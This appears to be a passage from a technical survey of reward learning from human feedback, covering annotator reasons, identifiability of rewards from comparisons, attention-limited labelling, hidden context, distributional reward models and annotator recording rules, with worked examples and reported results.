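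Teachers also make mistakes, and some examples, such as the platypus, fit no simple rule. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) allow up to k exceptions, for which the label or the named feature may be wrong. Their learner changes a rule only after the teacher has named the same difference several times, and it deletes rules that grow too long. They also prove that even with a perfect teacher, any algorithm must make a number of mistakes proportional to m² in the worst case.

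Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that the learner can change its rules immediately if it deletes any rule that reaches m conditions. This lowers the limit on mistakes to m(m − 1) + mk. With 10 groups (m) and 5 exceptions (k), the new limit is 140, compared with an earlier limit of 915 if all the exceptions could point to the same wrong feature. Each exception can still cause up to m mistakes, because a rule based on a false reason may survive until it reaches m conditions.

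*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) drops the assumption about groups. It considers any set of possible teachers, where a teacher consists of a rule for labelling examples and a rule for choosing which difference to name. For each set, the paper defines a dimension d, the largest number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence of examples can force. The best algorithm makes at most d mistakes if the true teacher belongs to the set.

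One of their examples shows how much a reason can add. Each item is an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and a single unknown feature determines its class. With labels alone, the learner can be wrong in every round, because infinitely many features always remain possible. With reasons, it makes at most one mistake. It answers "no" each time and points to an item whose features are all "no". The first time that answer is wrong, the teacher names the feature that determines the class.

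The advantage is less secure when the teacher makes errors. If the teacher may err in up to k rounds, the learner can restart whenever it has made d + 1 mistakes, because with a perfect teacher it would make at most d. Each restart means the teacher has erred at least once since the previous one, so the learner makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes in total. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that this bound cannot be improved much in general. For some sets of teachers, even a small rate of false reasons can therefore keep the learner making mistakes indefinitely.

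A developer could apply the method to chatbots by having a classifier compare each new answer with an earlier acceptable one. If the classifier accepted an answer about a medicine, the annotator might reply that this answer, unlike the earlier one, leaves out the maximum dose. If the new answer also contained a factual error, the classifier would not treat errors as harmless, and it would learn about them the first time it accepted an answer whose only fault was an error. But it would learn only which answers are unacceptable. A reward model must also learn how much worse an answer becomes when it has both faults, and the mistake bounds do not address this.

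### Reason tags for a navigating robot

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) tested reasons from human annotators on a simulated off-road robot. For each of 350 comparisons, an annotator chose the better of two routes and ticked one or more reason tags, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". One output of the reward model learned to predict the choice and another the tags. The loss for the tags counts every unticked tag as a "no".

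Nayak and colleagues then trained the robot on the ordinary task reward plus the learned human reward, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2. They also tried regularisation, which needs no reasons and penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. Three annotators compared the routes without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often they preferred each method's routes and how often the robot reached its goal without a collision, both in percent.

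| Training signal | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1 | 23.1 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| Choices and regularisation | 68.3 | 81.8 | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| All three | 67.2 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 73.3 |

Adding reasons to the choices doubled the preference score at the lower weight and nearly tripled it at the higher one. But regularisation alone did slightly better at the lower weight and much better at the higher one. When the model already had regularisation, adding reasons slightly lowered the preference score at both weights. The reasons still had some benefit, since the robot kept furthest from obstacles when the model had both reasons and regularisation.

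These results do not show whether the content of the reasons helped. The model trained on only about 315 comparisons, with the rest held back for validation, and predicting tags may have helped mainly by making the learned reward more stable, as regularisation does. Training on randomly shuffled tags would have helped to check this, because if they had improved the model as much as the real tags did, the annotators' reasons could not explain the improvement. The experiment is also a weak test of whether unticked tags show what did not matter, because those tags affect the reward only indirectly, through the layer that the reward and tag outputs share.

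### When silence is evidence

What an omission means depends mainly on what the developer asked annotators to record. In the 1,000-response example, 25% of the 400 responses with an error also contained harmful advice. Suppose the form asks for every fault, and annotators always record the error but miss the harm one time in ten. They will record only an error for 310 responses, of which 300 have nothing else wrong and 10 are also harmful. When annotators don't mention harm, the chance that it is present therefore falls from 25% to about 3%.

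With a single slot, annotators record an error for the same 300 responses and for 80 that are also harmful. The chance that a response with a recorded error is also harmful falls only from 25% to 21%, because most annotators who noticed the harm could not record it as well. The developer learns that the annotator preferred to name the error, perhaps because it was more serious or just easier to point to. If the instructions ask for the most serious fault and annotators follow them, naming one fault implies that any other was no worse. That would support the weaker version of ReCouPLe, but not the strict version or the swap.

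Allowing several reasons isn't quite the same as asking about each one. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008), in *Does "Yes or No" on the Telephone Mean the Same as "Check-All-That-Apply"?*, cite experiments in which people endorsed significantly more options when they had to answer yes or no to each than when they ticked all that applied. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only 'Select Some That Apply'* concludes that the yes-or-no format gives more accurate data. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* lists differences from 0.05% to 24%, with 7.3% in Pew's own study. An unticked box is still better evidence that a reason didn't matter than its omission when only one reason can be recorded, but instructions can weaken that evidence, as when AEGIS2.0 asks for a minimum set of categories.

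The developer may also not know whether annotators were trying to be informative. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a similar problem with demonstrations. Suppose a robot watches a person walk along a pavement and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone teaching the robot would have walked on the grass if it was allowed, so a robot that assumes it is being taught will conclude that the grass is probably forbidden. But a person who was just going somewhere might have chosen the pavement even if the grass was allowed.

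Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming teaching is at least as costly as wrongly assuming its absence. Their proof compares how well three pairings of person and robot do:

- A teacher with a robot that does not assume teaching does at least as well as an ordinary person with the same robot, because the teacher adapts to what that robot can learn.
- An ordinary person with that robot does at least as well as an ordinary person with a robot that assumes teaching, because the first robot has the correct model of the person.

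They then used demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom had an incentive to teach. The robot that assumed people were teaching did worse with ordinary demonstrations than the other robot did with teaching demonstrations. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot did no better by assuming so, and only 70% of them fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of an ordinary person. Annotators may vary in the same way, though the experiment used demonstrations rather than written reasons. A developer takes less risk by treating an omitted criterion as unknown rather than unimportant, unless the form asked for everything relevant.

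## The view that no method can recover what the label never carried

According to the views described so far, the missing criteria should be somewhere in the feedback. A fourth view is that the labels may never have contained this information, in which case the criteria are not identifiable and no method can recover them.

Suppose half the annotators judge only accuracy, half judge only safety, and each picks the response that is better on their own criterion. The vote is even if response B is 3 points more accurate than A and 1 point less safe, and it is also even if B is 1 point more accurate and 3 points less safe. If the two criteria have equal weight, B is better in the first case and worse in the second. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use these numbers to prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by their average value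 from comparisons alone. Recording reasons would help a little, because the developer would learn that half the annotators went by accuracy and half by safety, but still wouldn't know which response is better on balance.

These annotators never make mistakes. With Bradley-Terry noise, B would win 61% of the votes in the first case and 39% in the second, so the sizes of the differences would affect the vote. But noise doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 80% of annotators judge by tone and prefer A by 0.5, while 20% judge by safety and prefer B by 4.6. With the same noise, the vote is even, although B is better by 0.52 on average. If A and B trade places, the vote is still even, but A is better by 0.52. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when annotators differ in their rewards, no method can learn the average reward from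 anonymous comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They let each person value every response between 0 and 1, and use a constant β for how closely picks follow those values. At β = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each person contributes one comparison, then for any training method there is some population for which the best response has at least

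(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times the average value of what the method produces, even with unlimited data. At β = 5 this is about 2.5. Standard RLHF has a worst case of roughly β or more, about twice the minimum when β is large, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model can make it far worse. These are worst cases, and a population whose members mostly agree would lose much less.

### Differences that annotators do not notice

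Annotators who share the same values can also produce misleading labels if they examine some pairs more closely than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes each comparison by the formula

log-odds of picking A over B = default + attention × true reward difference.

The true reward difference is the one annotators would report after considering everything relevant. Attention is zero or positive and can vary from pair to pair. The default covers influences that don't grow with the true difference, such as response order or formatting. The Bradley-Terry model is this formula with a default of 0 and attention of 1. Xing takes the idea from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people stop examining a choice when learning more isn't worth the effort. The formula follows exactly from the theory only in a special case, so Xing treats the formula as a simplified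 description of annotators.

In this model, a vote can be nearly even because the responses are about equally good or because one is much better in a way that is hard to see. A reward model trained in the standard way gives the responses similar scores in both cases. If the hidden difference is a missing dosage warning, a dangerous answer will get nearly the same score as a safe one.

Xing gives an exact test of whether any set of scores can fit the votes. If scores r fit the votes, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), which add up to zero. The same holds for any longer loop of comparisons. Xing also proves the converse, that if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop, some set of scores fits them exactly.

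Votes pass this test if annotators pay equal attention to every pair, because that only multiplies all the scores by the same number. But votes can also pass when the scores are wrong. If annotators give every confident-sounding response the same undeserved bonus, the bonuses cancel around each loop, and the fitted reward includes them.

Unequal attention usually fails the test, and the fitted scores can then reverse the true order. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. The log-odds in favour of the better response are a small number ε when A is compared with B or C, and 5ε when B is compared with C. This could happen if B and C are almost identical except for a wrong dose in C, so the error stands out, while A is laid out differently and is harder to compare. The table uses ε = 0.4.

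| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Picks for the better response | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

Most annotators pick the better response in every pair. Around the loop, however, the log-odds add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores can fit them. Training then settles on a compromise in which each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For small log-odds, the probability of a win is about 1/2 plus a quarter of the log-odds. With equal numbers of each comparison and C's score set to zero, the conditions for A and B become

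2r(A) − r(B) = ε + ε = 2ε,
2r(B) − r(A) = −ε + 5ε = 4ε.

The solution is r(A) = 8ε/3 and r(B) = 10ε/3, so B ranks above A. At ε = 0.4 the approximation is inexact, but the true fit still gives B the higher score, 1.11 against 0.98 for A. B scores higher because it easily beats C, even though that win only shows that C's fault was easy to see.

A developer who ranked the responses by majority vote would have got the right order, so the failure in this example comes from Bradley-Terry training, not the labels.

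### Why more labels do not separate the causes

Xing's more general result applies to every method. Comparisons of one pair yield a single number, the log-odds, which depends on three unknowns: the true difference in reward, the annotators' attention to it, and their default preference. Suppose annotators pick A over B 60% of the time, for log-odds of about 0.4. With no default, the true difference could be 0.4 with attention of 1, or 4 with attention of 0.1. B could even be better by 1, if attention is 1 and a default of 1.4 favours A. For any set of rewards and any levels of attention, there are defaults that reproduce the votes exactly. A larger reward model would therefore fit the same votes without estimating the true rewards any better. A Bayesian prior, which specifies in advance which rewards are plausible, would select an answer, but the labels could not confirm it.

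If there are no defaults, the rewards must at least agree with the majority in each pair. This identifies the order of the responses if annotators have compared every pair and no vote is tied. The sizes of the differences between rewards remain undetermined, and a reward model needs them to set how much accuracy can make up for a lack of safety.

Xing gives each pair one level of attention, but attention can also differ between criteria. In the medicine example, the weights were 0.6 for accuracy and 0.8 for safety. If annotators gave full attention to accuracy but only a quarter as much to safety, their picks would imply a safety weight of 0.2. Comparing pairs with different trade-offs, which identified the weights earlier, would now reveal only each weight multiplied by the attention given to that criterion. A developer could not tell from the picks whether annotators cared little about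 safety or had trouble judging it.

Low attention makes labels much less informative even if the developer knows exactly how low it is. Suppose one of two responses is better by 1 point, there is no default, and the developer wants to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound is 4 labels when attention is 1, 325 when it is 0.1 and about 32,400 when it is 0.01. The bound grows as one over attention squared. A tenth of the attention moves the vote only a tenth as far from 50%, and since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, detecting that smaller shift takes a hundred times as many labels. With zero attention, no number of labels is enough. Choosing pairs more cleverly doesn't avoid this increase unless annotators examine the chosen pairs more closely.

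### A test on Arena votes

Xing applied the loop test to 57,477 votes from Arena, treating each AI model as an item with one score. Removing ties, pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and a few models not linked to the main group left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then split the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they cannot. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, weighted by number of votes.

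Random variation makes votes partly cyclic even when a single score per model explains the underlying preferences. Xing therefore fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% or more in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008), so a single score per model doesn't fully explain these votes.

However, the misfit is small. After a rough correction for noise, using the best scores loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, compared with the 1 bit in a fair coin toss. The result also depends on how the analyst counts ties. When each tie counts as half a win, p rises to 0.06, and the effect is no longer significant if pairs with few votes are also included.

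Xing also warns that the votes pool many people and many kinds of question, which could produce a cyclic part even if every annotator paid attention. Shirali and colleagues prove that people who each follow a Bradley-Terry model need not follow one as a group. The Arena result is therefore evidence against a single score, but it doesn't show whether annotators overlooked something or wanted different things.

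### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not available to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the criterion the annotator applied. They prove that if every pair is equally common in the data, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of being preferred to another response. Borda count is also a voting rule for combining the rankings of many voters.

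The scores must make each response's predicted wins match its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so if A wins more often on average than B, A's score must be higher. The ranking therefore reflects how often a response wins, not how much better it is.

In their worked case, response A is worth 10 to 60% of annotators and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone:

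| Response | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The Borda counts also include each response's comparison with itself, which counts as a tie. Training ranks B first, although A's average value is more than twice B's and A wins the vote between them.

These votes are almost the same as the 60%, 60% and 88% in Xing's example. Xing's annotators all agreed about the value of each response but did not examine some pairs closely enough, whereas these annotators see every difference but disagree about what the responses are worth. A developer with only the votes could not tell whether to help annotators look more closely or to find out why they disagree.

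Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common groups and three responses. The first group values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second group values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% moves the top rank from the second response to the first, even with unlimited data.

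Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses by average value when hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every response. This condition might roughly hold when annotators are sometimes tired or careless. It doesn't hold when some responses divide annotators much more than other responses do, as a risky but useful answer would if some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harm.

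### A range of scores for each response

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. One version gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the annotator chose A over B, its training loss is

−log Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives a probability to each of ten fixed scores. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects judgments of that response. The developer can then train the chatbot on a low point in the range, such as the 1st percentile, so that a response gets a good score only if it would do well under nearly every hidden context.

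They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which concern helpfulness and half harm. In the original data, the reward model could infer from the user's request which criterion applied. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other one. The reward models then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

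| Reward model | Labels used | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Single score | Harm | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Single score | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean and deviation, average score | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean and deviation, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Ten fixed scores, average score | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
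| Ten fixed scores, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Using a low percentile nearly halved the single score's failures, from 25.1% to 13.4%, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. The averages did worse than the single score, so the benefit came from scoring cautiously. The method also detected the mixture of criteria. In the version with a mean and deviation, the text of the response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all labels concerned helpfulness and 77% when all concerned harm, but only 53% with both. The relabelling made the criterion harder to infer than in the original data, so the gains might be smaller on the original data.

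This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof. The method assumes a form for the range of scores and treats the scores of two responses as independent draws, even though the same annotator judged both. It also doesn't need the true average to avoid responses on which the criteria conflict. But it would be just as cautious about a joke that some annotators enjoyed and others found dull.

A range for each response also doesn't record which annotators liked which response. If half the annotators like response A and half like B, the ranges are the same whether the same people like both or each response pleases a different half. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, therefore learn a set of complete reward functions. They put the comparisons in random order and discard the candidate rewards that get the first one wrong,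 then those that get the second wrong, and so on, skipping any comparison that would eliminate every remaining candidate. Repeating this with new orders, and making small random changes to the remaining candidates, produces rewards that satisfy different groups. On the same jailbreak test, the average of these rewards was higher for the harmful response in 17.6% of pairs, and their 10th percentile was higher in 15.0%, with helpfulness accuracy of about 66%. The method can represent conflicting preferences separately, but a developer still has to decide how to weigh them.

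### Which ambiguities are harmless

A developer doesn't always need the true reward, since two rewards that fit the data equally well may train the same chatbot. For example, adding a constant to all the scores for a question can't be detected from the picks and doesn't affect training. Multiplying all scores by a positive number keeps their order, but in RLHF it changes how much the reward counts relative to the penalty for drift.

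For a robot or another agent that acts in steps, more differences are harmless. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. A designer can assign any value Φ to each situation and use

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. If a robot gains 5 points on entering a room and loses 5 on leaving, then without discounting it gains nothing by going in and out. Over a whole path the added terms cancel, apart from the value of the starting situation, so the agent ranks its strategies as before. Rewards for impossible steps don't matter either. Nor does the way a reward is divided among the possible results of an action, as long as the expected reward stays the same.

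If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and compare whole paths of every possible kind, only harmless ambiguities remain. Their noise is useful because how often they choose the worse path depends on how much worse it is. But this doesn't hold if annotators depart from the model. If they overlook missing warnings, for example, their choices don't determine the safety weight, and that ambiguity affects whether the chatbot learns to include warnings.

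### Restrictions and extra measurements

The main objection to these impossibility results is that their assumptions are too permissive. Xing's proof lets attention and the default vary from pair to pair, but a developer can control some of these influences. Showing each response first half the time and averaging the log-odds for the two orders cancels a default that depends on position, but it wouldn't cancel a preference for longer responses.

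Attention may also follow a pattern. Ten responses to one question form 45 pairs. Without defaults, the 45 votes cannot determine all 54 unknowns, which are 9 differences in reward and 45 levels of attention. If attention depended on only five measurable features, such as length and technical vocabulary, there would be 14 unknowns. The votes could then usually determine them, apart from a common scale, but the accuracy of the results would depend on the assumption about attention.

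Votes can show which comparisons are hard, even under a weak assumption. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a condition from He and Natenzon. Suppose annotators pick A over B 80% of the time, A over C 70% and B over C 60%. If majorities are right, A leads C by more than it leads B, yet annotators pick A less often against C, so comparing A with C must be harder than comparing A with B. By similar reasoning, a developer could tell from the votes in Xing's example that annotators found A and C harder to compare than B and C.

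The other option is to collect a little more data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that an even vote could come from annotators who choose at random, from two groups with fixed and opposite preferences, or from annotators who have no preference but have to choose. Asking some annotators the same question twice separates the fixed preferences from the other two. If two annotators disagree 50% of the time, but an annotator contradicts their own earlier answer only 10% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. The second answer has to be independent of the first, which it won't be if annotators remember what they chose. Identifying the forced choices also requires letting annotators decline to choose.

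When each comparison is paired with another by the same annotator, Shirali and colleagues can partly correct the training objective for differences between people, though the correction is approximate. In the example with accuracy and safety judges, repeated questions would show that two fixed groups exist, but not how strongly each group feels.

Response times can supply some of the information that a choice leaves out. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

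*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can make the average preference identifiable even if each annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. The paper uses the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one of the responses. A strong preference reaches the threshold sooner. In the example where 80% slightly preferred A and 20% strongly preferred B, the votes for B would tend to be faster, which would reveal B's higher average. The estimate multiplies each choice, recorded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time, and averages the results.

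The proof assumes that all annotators have the same threshold. Otherwise, a cautious person could be mistaken for an undecided one. Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on 98 people choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 means an estimate perfectly matches the direction of the average preference, their method scored about 0.998. Choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994, so there was little left to gain on this task. Annotators of chatbot responses also spend time reading. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on recorded times, notes that its times include writing justifications and other annotation work. A developer who asks for a reason would need to time the choice separately.

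Response times, like the picks, depend on what the annotator notices. If low attention slows the build-up of evidence, a large difference that is hard to see will produce the same times and picks as a small difference that is easy to see. Echenique and colleagues' method would then estimate the average of attention multiplied by preference, which is zero for a missing warning that no annotator notices.

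## Does the choice of recorded reason follow a rule that can be known?

Statistical corrections for unrecorded criteria start from a recording rule, such as the hypothetical 80/20 split between errors and harm in the 1,000-response example. A developer with real feedback would have to find out how annotators choose which reason to give, and whether they choose the same way for every response.

### What annotators leave out when they have less room

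Two Nvidia data sets allow a rough comparison of justifications written with and without a length limit. HelpSteer3-Preference limited annotators to one or two sentences, and their justifications averaged 215 characters. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), set no such limit, and the average was 483.

For the newer data set, Wang and colleagues searched both collections for words linked to five criteria, such as "accurate" and "missing" for correctness, and "concise" and "detailed" for verbosity. The table gives the percentage of justifications that contained at least one such word.

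| Criterion | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 as a share of HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.7 | 49.4 | 73% |
| Coherence | 66.5 | 49.5 | 74% |
| Verbosity | 46.5 | 31.2 | 67% |
| Helpfulness | 39.2 | 16.5 | 42% |
| Complexity | 17.1 | 9.2 | 54% |

The percentages in each column add up to an average of 2.4 criteria per justification in HelpSteer2 and 1.6 in HelpSteer3. If the length limit caused the whole drop, annotators with less room kept about three-quarters of their mentions of correctness and coherence, but fewer than half of their mentions of helpfulness.

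The data sets differ in other ways, though. HelpSteer2 excluded programming tasks and languages other than English, while HelpSteer3 has large sections of both. HelpSteer2's guidelines told annotators to put instruction-following first, and "instruction" is one of only six keywords for helpfulness. HelpSteer3's guidelines moved instruction-following under correctness, which could explain much of the drop in helpfulness. They also asked for a separate explanation of each response's helpfulness score, so annotators may have given some of their reasons there.

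Keyword counts are a poor guide to annotators' reasons. In one sample justification from HelpSteer2, the annotator says that both responses are correct and prefers one for its style and formatting. A keyword count would list correctness as a reason for this preference, though correctness did not affect it. An annotator who calls an answer "detailed" may be praising its completeness, but the count treats the word as a mention of verbosity.

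The counts also vary greatly with the method. The original HelpSteer2 analysis used the same keywords but found correctness in only 12.9% of justifications, while an AI classifier found it in 61.4%. Coherence appeared in 3.5% of justifications in the original keyword count, 66.5% in the later keyword count, and 30.3% in the classifier's count. The original analysis used only one justification per comparison, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Even a perfect count would not reveal the recording rule, because it would not show how often each criterion mattered.

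Guidelines can change the reasons annotators write down without changing what influences their judgments. The classifier found stylistic qualities, such as being friendly or engaging, in only 5.9% of HelpSteer2 justifications, which the researchers attribute to their instruction to focus on substance. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, length should rarely affect the ranking directly, and annotators should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses. Yet the preferred responses in the English-language sections were 9% to 19% longer on average, perhaps because annotators liked more complete answers. A chatbot trained with a reward model fitted to those sections wrote answers more than three times as long as before.

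### Errors that a confident tone hides

A better test compares what annotators record with what is actually wrong in the text. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected judgments of 900 texts, most of them written by language models. One group of online workers checked each text for ten kinds of error, marking each kind present or absent. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

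The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request's content had much smaller effects. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the study is weak evidence of how people weigh them. Refusals are also much easier to spot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, workers agreed at 0.94 about refusals and 0.64 about factual errors.

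In a further experiment, the researchers told language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. They hid these instructions from the workers, who again checked for errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 responses themselves for each kind of error. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found a factual error. The last column corrects all the workers' figures by dividing them by 0.21, the share of factual errors they recorded in ordinary responses.

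| Tone | Found by workers | Found by researchers | Workers' figure as a share of researchers' | Workers' figure after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 57% | 33.5 |
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 | 21% | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 9% | 10.4 |

The corrected figure is right for ordinary responses, because the factor came from them, but badly wrong for the others. It implies that cautious responses contain errors three times as often as assertive ones, whereas the researchers found errors in them half as often. The workers had wrongly ranked cautious responses as the more error-prone, and multiplying every figure by the same factor cannot change that ranking.

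The workers in this experiment answered a separate question about each kind of error, with instructions to look up facts online. Tone therefore affected their answers even though they did not have to choose one reason. A form that allowed only one reason would add another source of distortion.

A developer could instead estimate a separate recording rate for each tone, but would need to know in advance that tone matters. Hosking and colleagues also varied how complex the language was, which had little effect on the share of factual errors that workers recorded (20% for simple language and 24% for complex). Length, formatting or technical vocabulary might matter as much as tone, and each would need its own audit. The audits would also have to be large. If the researchers divided their 300 responses evenly among the five writing styles they tested, each rate in the table is based on only about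 6 to 15 errors.

A reward model trained on such records would learn to penalise errors less when the response sounds assertive. Workers' ratings of assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), so a model trained on the overall scores would reward an assertive tone as well. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways besides their use of feedback.

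No direct replication of the tone experiment appears to have been published. A related check in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) suggests that workers also record errors that aren't there. The researchers re-examined 108 errors that workers had marked in automatically generated texts and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification test. If some records in the tone experiment were also false, the workers caught even fewer real errors than the table suggests.

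Hosking and colleagues found a possible source of false records. As an attention check, they sometimes showed workers a response written for a different request. Such a response is irrelevant but no more likely to be untrue, yet workers marked these responses as less factual and more self-contradictory. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an overall impression and then judge individual errors to match it.

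### Labels that people choose and questions that developers choose

Complementary labels allow a cleaner test of whether people follow a fixed rule. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed online workers small photos whose true classes were known. For each photo, the workers saw four random class names and picked one that did not apply. If they had picked evenly among the wrong names, their labels would have followed the uniform rule that many corrections assume.

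When workers labelled photographs by choosing a class to rule out, they favoured familiar names, choosing "pizza" and "torch" more often than "cardigan" and "alp". Their choices also depended on what was in the photograph. When it showed a vehicle, they tended to rule out animals. Depending on the dataset, between 2.8% and 5.2% of the labels mistakenly ruled out the true class.

The researchers trained classifiers on these labels with a method that predicts the workers' records from the true class. One version of the method assumed the uniform rule, and another used the rule measured from the workers' choices and the known classes. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of a classifier trained on artificial labels that did follow the uniform rule and contained no mistakes.

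| Collection | Artificial uniform labels | Human labels, uniform rule assumed | Human labels, measured rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 10 classes | 64.2 | 34.8 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR, 20 classes | 21.5 | 8.0 | 20.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 10 classes | 36.3 | 23.9 | 30.2 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 classes | 12.6 | 6.3 | 10.6 |

Knowing the rule helped in every collection, but it recovered about 90% of the lost accuracy with the 20 CIFAR classes and only about 11% with the 10 classes. The method also mattered. On three of the four collections, using the measured rule to reconstruct the true loss gave lower accuracy than assuming the uniform rule.

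Much of the remaining loss came from the workers' mistakes. Their mistake rate of 4% is high for this task, because with ten classes someone who ignored the photograph would rule out the true class only 10% of the time. Removing the wrong labels from the 10-class CIFAR data brought accuracy close to the level reached with artificial labels.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the rule varied between photographs within a class. They replaced each label with a random draw from all the choices workers had made for that class. Accuracy changed by less than 4 points for every method they tested. For these photographs, a single table of probabilities for each class described the rule well enough.

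This is the best evidence that human recording rules can be simple enough to correct. But the researchers controlled much of the process, since they drew the four options at random and each photograph had one true class. An annotator who explains a preference, by contrast, can name any criterion. A confident tone can also keep the annotator from noticing a factual error, while it is much easier to see that a photograph of a truck does not show a cat.

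Developers can control even more of the process by choosing the criterion themselves. Wang, Ishida and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*, propose selecting a class at random and asking whether the example belongs to it. Their assumption, called selection completely at random, is

P(label k is recorded | example x, k does not apply) = c_k,

where c_k is a constant. The constants can differ between classes, but for any one class the probability must be the same for every example outside it. They also treat each class as a separate yes-or-no problem, which suits faults that can occur together, although their theory still assumes one true class per example.

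The same idea would help with the 1,000-response example, where the recording rate for harm depended on whether there was also an error. Suppose the developer tosses a coin for each response to decide whether to ask about errors or harm. If annotators answer correctly, they will record about half the cases of harm, whether or not the response also contains an error. Doubling the count would give the right total of 200, and doubling the reward model's predictions would give the right penalties.

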